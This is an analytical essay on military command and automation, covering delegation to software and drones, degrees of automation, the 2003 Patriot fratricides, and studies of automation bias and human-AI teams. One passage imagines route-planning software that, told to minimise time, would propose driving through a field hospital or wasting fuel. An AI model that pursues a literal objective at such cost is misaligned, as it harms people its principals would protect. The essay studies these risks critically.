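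Van Creveld concluded that armies that reduced their need for information generally did better than those that tried to satisfy it. His evidence is a handful of campaigns he chose himself, and the army most closely associated with mission command lost both world wars, though largely for reasons that had little to do with how it gave orders. Mission command also requires competent subordinates and superiors who can resist interfering. Brehmer's participants did not delegate more decisions to local crews even when long delays made it sensible to do so, and officers may find delegating equally hard.

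Better networks could make this worse. *Tyranny of the Immediate* argues that digital command systems undermine mission command. A brigade commander who can watch each tank on a screen will be tempted to direct it, like the generals in their helicopters. But the same network could give a battalion commander pictures and forecasts that only a division used to have, making her better able to act alone.

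*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that AI changes the balance between centralisation and decentralisation, and that Western armies may be especially well placed to benefit because of their tradition of delegating. The commander who sees the AI's output still decides who may give orders based on it, so the technology alone does not determine that balance.

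Some tasks may require both styles in turn. *Mission Command when waging cyber operations*, by Josefsson, Anderson and colleagues, concludes that mission command remains relevant in cyber operations but has to alternate with direct control. In the crossing, the brigade similarly has to control the bridge closely until the last tank is over, and can then leave each battalion to fight for its part of the ridge.

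### A subordinate and a machine as delegates

Speed is a good reason to delegate to a machine. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 100 kilometres in about a minute, and even the best-informed local officer may not respond in time. Machines also do not tire and can compare thousands of timetables. But delegation within an army relies on things officers seldom write down, because they have always been able to take them for granted in one another.

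Intent is one of the things command has to produce. An order states only part of what a commander wants. Pigeau and McCann call the rest implicit intent, the expectations that people absorb from shared training, custom and experience. The tank battalion commander knows without being told that she should not drive through the field hospital, use up the fuel the division needs tomorrow, or lose half her tanks to arrive ten minutes early. Software instructed to minimise the time to the ridge might propose all of these, because none of them breaks its instruction.

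The contrast was sharper when programs followed only explicit rules. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may well treat a hospital as important without being told to. It is then hard for the commander to know how far its inferences will match hers. With a subordinate, she has evidence from exercises they did together. She can also ask the subordinate to restate the order in their own words, which armies call a back-brief. A language model can write an excellent back-brief, but a good paraphrase is weak evidence of what the system will do at 03:00 when the bridge is late. Trials under similar conditions would be better evidence.

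A subordinate can also question an order. The engineer may object that three hours is too short for this river, or ask whether the commander knows about the soft ground beyond the landing. Such objections can correct the commander's understanding of the situation as well as the plan. Designers can build software to do something similar, such as flag a timetable that puts two columns on one road or report that a river depth is missing. The software will do this reliably only for the kinds of problem its designers foresaw or its training covered.

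People don't always use their ability to object. An officer on the *Vincennes* did not check a false report that the aircraft was descending before he passed it on. Software that automatically compared the reported altitude with the recorded one would not have depended on his attention. It may be best to have software check what can be measured and to keep a person nearby who is free to ask whether the order makes sense.

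Commanders and machines differ more clearly in answerability. A battalion commander has to account for what she did and may lose her post or face a court. Knowing this beforehand can make her careful, though it can also make her timid. A machine has no career or liberty to lose. It can leave an exact record, which is often better than an officer's memory, as the *Vincennes* investigation showed. But a record only explains what happened. Someone still has to answer, including under the law, for having used the machine in those conditions.

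### Whether only humans command

Pigeau and McCann treat it as an axiom that "only humans command", and hold that technology, doctrine and procedures must all support human command. They define command as the creative expression of human will in pursuit of a mission, and control as the structures and processes that make command possible and manage its risks.

That definition makes the claim true whatever machines can do, so the claim is not evidence about their abilities. Official definitions have a similar effect. The American one describes command and control as the exercise of authority by "a properly designated commander". Software cannot hold such a post at present because of a rule that governments could change. Niven, in *Anatomy of Command and Control*, a paper from the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues that current doctrinal definitions will probably not suit future command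 systems. His own definition, like Brehmer's theory, starts from purpose. It covers relationships and activities that make collective action purposeful, coherent and effective, and does not require people to perform them.

The positions can be reconciled. Brehmer's theory describes the work a command system has to do, without specifying who or what does it. Pigeau and McCann are concerned with whose will the work expresses and who bears the responsibility. A program could collect the reports, work out that the crossing is a race and write the timetable, while a person could still choose the mission and accept the expected losses. For that person's role to be more than a formality, they have to understand the plan well enough to refuse it.

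*Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI* raises separate, empirical doubts about machine judgement. It argues that AI cannot effectively, reliably or safely complement human understanding of the strategic environment, let alone replace it, and that the spread of AI makes human involvement more important. This argument is strong for questions such as what an enemy government intends, but much weaker as an objection to using software to calculate when a bridge will be ready.

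Extending mission command to uncrewed systems would test these distinctions. Some researchers imagine machine teammates that act independently and take the initiative to direct people during a mission. A more modest version would give a group of drones a purpose and limits. They might be told to protect the bridge by watching the eastern approaches until 08:00, to report any column of more than ten vehicles, not to fire, and to come back if they lose the radio link for twenty minutes. The drones would choose their own flight paths. The brigade would need less radio traffic, which is valuable when the enemy is jamming it.

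Then the tanks cross at the ford, two kilometres away. An infantry lieutenant with the same task would probably see that the ford now needs protection, and would move some of her platoon or at least ask. Drones that follow the literal task would keep watching the approaches to a bridge that nobody is using. A more capable system might recognise the change, but it might also misread another situation and leave a bridge that still mattered. Before letting it move on its own judgment, the commander would need to know how often it makes each kind of mistake, and she cannot learn that by stating the purpose well in her order.

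## What happens to people when steps of a decision are automated

The drones guarding the bridge watched and reported without help but had no permission to fire. Armed forces often automate decisions this way, giving some steps to machines and leaving the rest to people. Experiments suggest that whether having less to do helps people perform the remaining steps better depends on which steps the machine takes over and whether it is working properly at the time.

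### Four stages, each automated to some degree

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) begin by observing that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Their model has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These resemble Brehmer's functions, except that choosing an action is a separate stage.

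A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of these degrees in 1978. At a low level, the computer offers a person several options. Higher up, it may carry out one option unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it acts alone.

| Tool | Stage | Degree | What the officer still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed that merges radar and drone video | Gathering | High, if software also steers the sensors | Interprets the picture, chooses and fires |
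| A list of contacts ranked by threat | Analysis | High | Chooses which contacts to engage, and with what |
| One recommended engagement | Choice | High, but she can refuse it | Approves or refuses, then fires |
| Automatic firing | Action, usually with the other three stages | Full, or just below if she can stop it | Watches and perhaps intervenes |

The threat list can become a recommendation. If officers always engage whatever is at the top, the software is choosing their targets, although its designers meant it only to analyse threats.

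One weapon system can also combine different degrees of automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its automation is fairly high in the first three stages and low in the last, because a person controls the firing. By then the machine has already worked out the answer that the person accepts or rejects.

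Parasuraman and his co-authors used the model to advise designers, who they said could automate gathering and analysis to a very high degree, especially with very reliable software. For decisions about lethal force or safety, they recommended only a moderate degree of automation, so that the operator takes part in the steps leading up to the choice and makes the choice.

### A targeting task with advice that was sometimes wrong

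Crocoll and Coury had tested part of this idea in 1990 with a simulated air defence task. Some participants received information about a target, and others received a recommendation about how to identify it. Neither aid was perfectly reliable, but the imperfect recommendations did more harm than the imperfect information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published a more realistic test in 2007, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe in detail. Participants saw a map of enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to engage it. Software helped them in one of four ways:

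- **Information only:** a list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them.
- **Low decision automation:** all the possible pairings, ranked.
- **Medium decision automation:** the three best pairings.
- **High decision automation:** the single best pairing.

The experimenters also varied how often the decision aid was right, which was either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

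When the advice was correct, participants were more accurate, and decision automation helped them more than the information list did. The gain was largest when the automation gave a single best pairing. Reliable decision automation also made participants significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply with all three forms of decision automation, but not with the information list.

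The complete ranked list misled people even though it showed every option. An officer who sees all 400 routes for her supply column, ranked by software, may therefore be little safer than one who sees three. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people with the information list still had to judge the value of each pairing themselves, while people with a ranking could skip that work.

Wrong advice did more harm when it came from the aid that was 80 per cent accurate than from the one that was 60 per cent accurate, probably because people rely more on a more accurate aid. Suppose an officer handles 100 engagements. The more accurate aid is wrong in 20 of them, and if she trusts it and catches only a quarter of its errors, 15 get through. The less accurate aid is wrong in 40, but if she distrusts it and catches three quarters of its errors, only 10 get through. She would also spend more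 time checking the less accurate aid and would probably reject some of its good advice, so it isn't necessarily the better purchase. But an armed force can't tell from an aid's accuracy alone how accurate an officer will be when she uses it.

The advantage of automating only information also depends on whether the officer can see the underlying data. If her screen just labels a contact "hostile", the software has automated nothing beyond analysis, but she has little more to reason from than if it had told her to fire. Parasuraman co-wrote both the model and the experiment that supports it, so independent evidence is especially useful.

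### The higher the tree, the farther it falls

More automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect" because a taller tree falls farther. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the effect on a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

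Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects. The analysts therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by score, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A value of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, −1 that it always went with a lower one, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
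|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around her and what is likely to happen next. The analysts also counted it as poor when participants followed wrong advice without noticing the error, as happened in Rovira's experiment. The second row covers a different problem, in which the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand.

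The benefit in normal use is the best-supported of the four results. The evidence that automation lightens people's workload is mixed. Six of the 12 experiments found a lighter workload with more automation, four found no difference, and in two, people reported more work. The average effect was not statistically significant. Automation can also create work, since someone has to set it up, monitor it and interpret what it does.

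The analysts also looked separately at six experiments in which the machine went from analysing information to helping choose an action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 in normal use and −0.90 after a breakdown, so they concluded that the danger increases most at this step. However, the results they list for each experiment suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group. The conclusion agrees with Rovira's results and may well be right, but the −0.90 is much weaker evidence for it than it appears.

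Whether more automation is worth having depends on how often it fails. Suppose officers make mistakes in 5 per cent of cases with a modest aid and 2 per cent with an advanced one, as long as both work. When the aid fails, they make mistakes in 20 per cent of cases if they are used to the modest aid and in 60 per cent if they are used to the advanced one. If q is the share of cases in which the aid fails, the advanced aid leads to fewer mistakes when

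0.02(1 − q) + 0.60q < 0.05(1 − q) + 0.20q

This is true when q is below about 0.07, or one case in 14. If a mistake made during a failure does ten times as much harm as any other, the limit drops to about one case in 134. The percentages are invented, but the calculation would also work with measured ones. It requires a figure for how badly people perform after a failure, which a supplier who tests only the software can't provide.

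### Whether experts fall as far

The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They did not find the trade-off it predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect, and another defender has since blamed the result on weaknesses in the method. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models based on human information processing describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of artificial situations. They have also examined several airline accidents to show that "automation failure" is more complicated than in laboratory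 experiments where a machine simply stops working.

Experts are likely to do better than students because they know the plant, have colleagues and alarms, and have practised for breakdowns. But expert crews are scarce, so experiments with them tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect. One negative result is a reason to doubt that the effect is as strong in officers as in students, but it is too little evidence to dismiss the student findings.

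Research on partially automated cars is also inconclusive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. The comparison is relevant to air defence because drivers, like radar crews, may watch a system work correctly for hours before they have to intervene.

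### Why taking over is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. The remaining work is usually the hardest part. Operators must also take over when something goes wrong, so they need more skill than before, but the automation has given them less practice.

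One difficulty is that an officer supervising an automated task doesn't know the situation as well as if she had been doing the task herself. She has probably turned her attention to other work, which is often why the task was automated. People also tend to remember things better when they have produced them themselves. An officer who has approved ten recommended targets may not remember why each one was dangerous, as she would if she had chosen them.

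Hancock (2014), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, found some evidence that leaving people one action in a partly automated task can help. In this small study, twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which they had to track, monitor and attack targets. A computer did none, some or all of the targeting, while the pilots always did the tracking and monitoring by hand. They responded faster in the monitoring task when they still released the weapon themselves.

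Watching for a rare failure is also tiring. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls it an unrealistic demand. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years. In his experience, long periods without trouble make operators complacent, and they stop making checks they would otherwise consider sensible.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Airlines have found it in pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls. Simulator sessions are the usual remedy, but Hawley doubts they are enough, because the emergencies where people most need to intervene are also the hardest to simulate. He rejects the common belief that operators of automated systems need less training. They have to know how to do the task and understand how the system reaches its results, or they won't know when to overrule it.

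Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend adaptive automation, in which the degree of automation changes during an operation. The system might take over more work when an operator is overloaded and hand some back when she has time, which would keep her in practice. They report that this improved performance, awareness and the balance of workload in simulated missions with several uncrewed vehicles. Critics object that it makes the system less predictable. An operator who isn't sure which steps the machine is doing may give it an order that has a different effect from the one she intended, as a Patriot officer did in 2003.

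### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost any incoming object would have been a target and commanders would have accepted great risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles may all be present. Hawley calls its rules for classifying objects "brittle", meaning they handled clear cases well but ambiguous ones badly.

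When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident, and the Army came to trust the system. It also gave crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the consequences, but he could not persuade the people responsible for the system and its training.

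During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. By Hawley's count, these were two of the system's 11 engagements.

| | British Tornado, March 2003 | US Navy F-18, April 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system reported | An anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar | A ballistic missile |
| What caused the report | The Tornado | Radar interference; there was no missile |
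| What the soldiers did | Fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed | Made the launchers ready, after which the system fired |
| What commanders changed next | Put launchers on standby but left automatic mode on | Required Air Force approval for every shot |

Commanders introduced the standby rule after the first shootdown because they wanted a second look at each target. The system could still select targets automatically, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. When the false ballistic missile appeared, the tactical director, who was the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. He either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

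The interceptor then switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile, but found the F-18, which happened to be nearby. Hawley doesn't believe the crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft, since as far as they could tell, they were shooting at a missile.

In both cases the original error was in the analysis stage, where the model's designers were most willing to accept extensive automation. Their advice favoured very reliable software, and Patriot's classification was not reliable enough. The shootdowns also show that the information a system gives people can largely determine what they decide. Once Patriot had labelled a Tornado as a missile about to hit the radar, the rules of engagement and the crew's training left little to decide. Unlike the computers on the *Vincennes*, Patriot itself gave wrong information, and people who trusted it had no strong reason to check.

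An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and had not done so. Hawley calls this judgement hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The board itself criticised that training for drilling set procedures at the expense of critical thinking. Another officer on the inquiry told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

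In the events he describes, Hawley had lost an argument and turned out to be right, so he may give the mode of operation more weight than someone else would. The figure of two in 11 is the share of Patriot's engagements that hit friendly aircraft. The share of friendly aircraft that it mistook for enemies must have been far smaller. This made the crews' problem harder, because a system that had labelled nearly every passing aircraft correctly gave them little practice in doubting it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, which examines automation in air defence, discusses the two shootdowns alongside those of three airliners, including Iran Air 655.

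Requiring Air Force approval ended the accidents, but it also effectively removed Patriot from the war because, as Hawley notes, there is often too little time to obtain approval before a ballistic missile arrives. No more ballistic missiles came, which he considers lucky. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a shot. It put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the system's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But the courses did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In tests of new software, crews kept making similar errors, especially when events departed from the script.

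The Army had asked Hawley's laboratory for help after Major General Michael Vane wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer was largely that this can't be done. In his view, a system that is officially under human control is fully automatic in practice if its crew lacks adequate training. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of work.

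### When there is no time to choose

Hawley nevertheless supports highly automated air defence in some situations. His main example is a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires so many ballistic missiles at once that people could not authorise each interception. An operator who distrusts the system and keeps interrupting it may then do more harm than one who trusts it too much.

Suppose 20 apparent missiles arrive over two minutes, and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each one. She can check only eight in either mode, and the mode determines what happens to the other 12. In semi-automatic mode, they get through because no one has authorised a shot at them, while in automatic mode the system fires at all of them without a check. If all 12 are missiles, automatic mode is better. If one is an airliner, it survives in semi-automatic mode, but 11 missiles get through.

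More operators would help up to a point. Three could check 24 contacts in two minutes if they divided the work without overlap and had an independent way to identify each contact. If they all relied on labels from the same software, their checks would take time but add little safety.

The argument that people have too little time to decide is convincing for ballistic missiles in particular, because they are fast and carry no people. Yet the batteries that shot down the F-18 were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, and this restriction did not protect the pilot. It could work only if the system correctly identified ballistic missiles and the interceptor hit the object the system had selected.

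People can make some of the decisions earlier, when they have time. Hours before an attack, a commander can find out where friendly aircraft will fly, decide which sectors and periods justify automatic mode, and make sure that everyone who can give orders to the launchers knows which mode the launchers are in. Formal rules for automated defences rely partly on such advance limits. Such planning could keep friendly pilots out of the area where the system might fire on them because of a false track, though it wouldn't correct a false track once the system was running.

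## Whether officers correct the machine's advice

An officer who has time to check a machine's advice can still rely on it either more or less than its accuracy justifies. Over-reliance includes automation bias, in which someone follows a machine although other available evidence shows it is wrong. Under-reliance includes algorithm aversion, in which someone rejects advice that would have improved the decision.

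Relying too little on a machine can be as deadly as relying on it too much. Over-reliance can kill the wrong people, and an officer who dismisses a correct missile warning may lose her ship. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion because, in its account, the crew rejected correct output from Aegis. The example fits only partly, since one officer passed on the false report of a descent without checking his console, and he can hardly have rejected what it showed.

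### When a human check makes the results worse

A simple formula shows how the two mistakes combine. Let r be the machine's accuracy, c the chance that the person corrects wrong advice, and o the chance that she overrides right advice:

Error of the pair = (1 − r)(1 − c) + r·o

The first term covers machine errors that she lets through. The second covers right answers that she spoils.

If a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an officer overrides 5 per cent of its right answers, she adds 4.5 errors. If she also corrects half of the machine's ten wrong answers, five remain, so the pair errs in 9.5 per cent of cases, slightly less than the machine's 10 per cent. If she corrects only 30 per cent of them, seven remain, and the pair errs in 11.5 per cent of cases, more than the machine would alone.

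Officers improve on the machine only if c is more than r/(1 − r) times as large as o. This condition becomes harder to meet as machines improve.

| Machine's accuracy | Share of wrong answers the officer must correct to break even, if she overrides 5% of right ones |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible: she spoils about five answers per 100 cases and can correct at most one |

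The table holds c and o constant whatever the machine's accuracy. But people tend to check an accurate aid less, as Rovira's targeting experiment suggested, so both may fall as r rises. An officer who seldom does the task unaided may also lose the skill she needs to spot errors. The formula also leaves out the time checking takes.

It also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose every piece of advice is a proposal to strike, and hitting a wrong target does ten times as much harm as sparing a right one. The machine alone would do 100 units of harm in 100 cases. The officer who corrects only 30 per cent of its errors would reduce that to 74.5, even though the two together would make more errors than the machine alone. A human check can therefore be worth keeping even when it increases the number of errors, if it catches enough of the worst ones.

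### West Point cadets and an aircraft to identify

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for automation bias. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the wings, wing tips and tail. After answering, they usually received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

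| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right | 229 | 718 |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The estimated rates are adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues also give lower rates, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

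They also report that algorithm aversion was about equally common in both groups, at 44 and 45 per cent, and far more common than automation bias. The evidence for this is weak because the count seems to include everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, and many of them must have been right already. If half of the advice was correct, 89 per cent of the cadets' responses to that half would count as aversion.

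The study does not report c and o, but they can be roughly estimated by assuming that the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers. On that assumption, the cadets ended up wrong in about 12 per cent of the rounds with right advice, and right in about 69 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice. With a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, cadets who behaved this way would be wrong in about 14 per cent of cases, against 10 per cent for the machine alone. They might well have deferred more to a machine they had seen succeed nine times in ten. Still, people who resist bad advice can do worse than the machine alone if they also hold on to their own wrong answers.

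The comparison does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and more of them were studying science or engineering. They also took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little but accept that they cannot prove training was the cause. A stronger background in AI did not predict who resisted wrong advice, which counts against the idea that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them. The public's practice score of 52 per cent is about what guessing between two answers would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser.

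### A little knowledge of AI

The public's results came from a larger survey experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It examined how often people changed their answer after advice from an AI, and how this varied with their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and whether they had used it.

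People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, so the curve alone does not show who relied on the AI too much. The share of changes that were improvements is more informative. Among people who had done badly during practice, it rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. But the top end of the curve is uncertain because the sample included few real experts. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

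Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right did so about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and telling people that the AI had been tested extensively raised it by less than 2 points.

### What officers say they trust

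Cadets have not yet commanded a unit in war. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a more experienced group, officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports the results. The survey used a conjoint design, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to estimate how much each one matters. Each officer rated nine versions of a new military technology that used AI.

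On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise version and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when that number was highest. Officers also trusted the technology more under international regulation. Its adoption by China or Russia made no clear difference.

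One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95 per cent accurate when no human could be held accountable. If all errors were equally harmful, a human checker could do little to improve such a system. At 95 per cent accuracy, an officer who overrode one right answer in 20 would have to catch nearly every wrong one to avoid increasing the total number of errors.

Lushenko's results reveal little about how a general would treat a machine's advice on whether to start a war, although he presents them as evidence about strategic decisions. The scenario concerned technology that Army forces use in a war already under way, for tasks such as strikes and relaying communications.

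What officers say about trust may also differ from what they do. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members generally question the merits of teaming up with machines. Yet *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) warns that officers can approve the use of tools they do not trust. If an officer distrusts a tool but has orders to use it, her trust score doesn't show whether she will check it carefully or approve its output and regard the result as someone else's responsibility.

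### From a survey to combat

Survey experiments have an advantage over evidence from war. The researchers know the right answer and can randomly choose who receives wrong advice, so they can measure how the advice changes people's decisions. In war, no one could responsibly give officers false advice about real targets, and the truth about a target may never be known.

But participants in these surveys had little to lose. The cadets earned a small amount of course credit for taking part, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. They had no other duties and no superior asking why they had not fired. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. These conditions might make officers rely more on a machine, while real consequences might make them more careful, so the cadets' 8.3 per cent is a poor predictor of behaviour in combat.

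The experiments were also too short for complacency to develop. A typical cadet finished in 12 minutes and received advice that was wrong about half the time. A Patriot crew might watch a system work correctly for months before it made a dangerous mistake. The aircraft task tested for only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice, and could not detect the other, overlooking a threat because the software gave no warning.

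Real officers also work under procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army instructs its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the individual's bias. A cadet who rejects advice in a survey may follow the same advice on duty because the procedure requires it.

The results may not apply to other tasks either. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Someone can check an aircraft's wing shape against a picture in seconds, but a staff officer who receives a 40-page plan has nothing similar to check it against.

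### Human-AI pairs in 106 experiments

Civilian research offers far more data on how people and AI perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

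| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| … in tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| … in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| … when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| … when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, then, AI helped people, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Which comparison matters to a commander depends on what she is allowed to do. If law or policy requires a person to decide, the alternative is a person without help, so the AI is usually worth having. If the machine could act alone, as in missile defence, she also needs to know whether adding a person improves its decisions.

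In two of the tasks, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less than the AI scored alone. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, better than either scored alone.

In the bird task, the pair erred in 10 per cent of cases and the AI in 27 per cent, so by the pair-error formula, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. By the same formula, if people corrected a third of the AI's errors in the review task, they must also have overridden about 18 per cent of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

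The experiments' results varied widely, and much of the variation remains unexplained. The comparison also slightly favours the better performer, because it was chosen after the results were in and part of its lead may be luck. A commander usually has to choose beforehand. The experiments also predate recent AI systems. If machines now outperform people at more tasks, pairs will do worse more often, unless people have also become better at judging when to defer. The West Point study did not compare the cadets' final accuracy with that of an AI working alone, so it cannot settle this.

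In nearly all the experiments, the AI made a complete recommendation and a person had the final say. Only three divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but so uncertain that it could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues still think designers should give AI only the parts it clearly does better.

### Four possible remedies

Kahn and colleagues favour training as the remedy, but neither aircraft experiment tested it, because the researchers did not assign anyone to a course. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers rely on it more before they learn its faults, but the curve compares different people and does not follow anyone through training. Researchers could test training better by randomly assigning officers to practise with a system that sometimes fails. They would need to measure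 both c and o, because a course that taught officers to reject all advice would score well on c alone.

A machine could also display how likely each answer is to be right, which should help because the officer could concentrate on the doubtful ones. For example, a machine might make ten errors in 100 cases and flag 20 cases as uncertain, including eight of the errors. If the officer checks only those 20, corrects half of the errors among them and overrides 5 per cent of the right answers, the final decision is wrong in 6.6 per cent of all cases. If the officer checked all 100 with the same accuracy, it would be wrong in 9.5 per cent. If the machine flagged 20 cases at random, checking them would barely reduce the errors.

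Vaccaro and colleagues found that displayed confidence made no significant difference on average. The cadets did respond to a related cue, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, and in real life it would often be sensible. In the experiment, however, the tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. Assurances about testing therefore protect an officer only to the extent that they are accurate.

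Explanations made no significant difference either in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, and designs that prompted people to verify the advice independently were more helpful. If a Patriot system had explained its label by describing the false track, the explanation would not have given the crew an independent way to check the label.

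Requiring officers to record their own judgement before they see the advice could reduce its influence. Neither aircraft experiment can show whether it does, because every participant had to answer first. Members of the public who answered first still followed wrong AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, so the requirement would not remove that influence entirely. It also takes time, because the officer has to make the assessment that the machine was meant to make for her.

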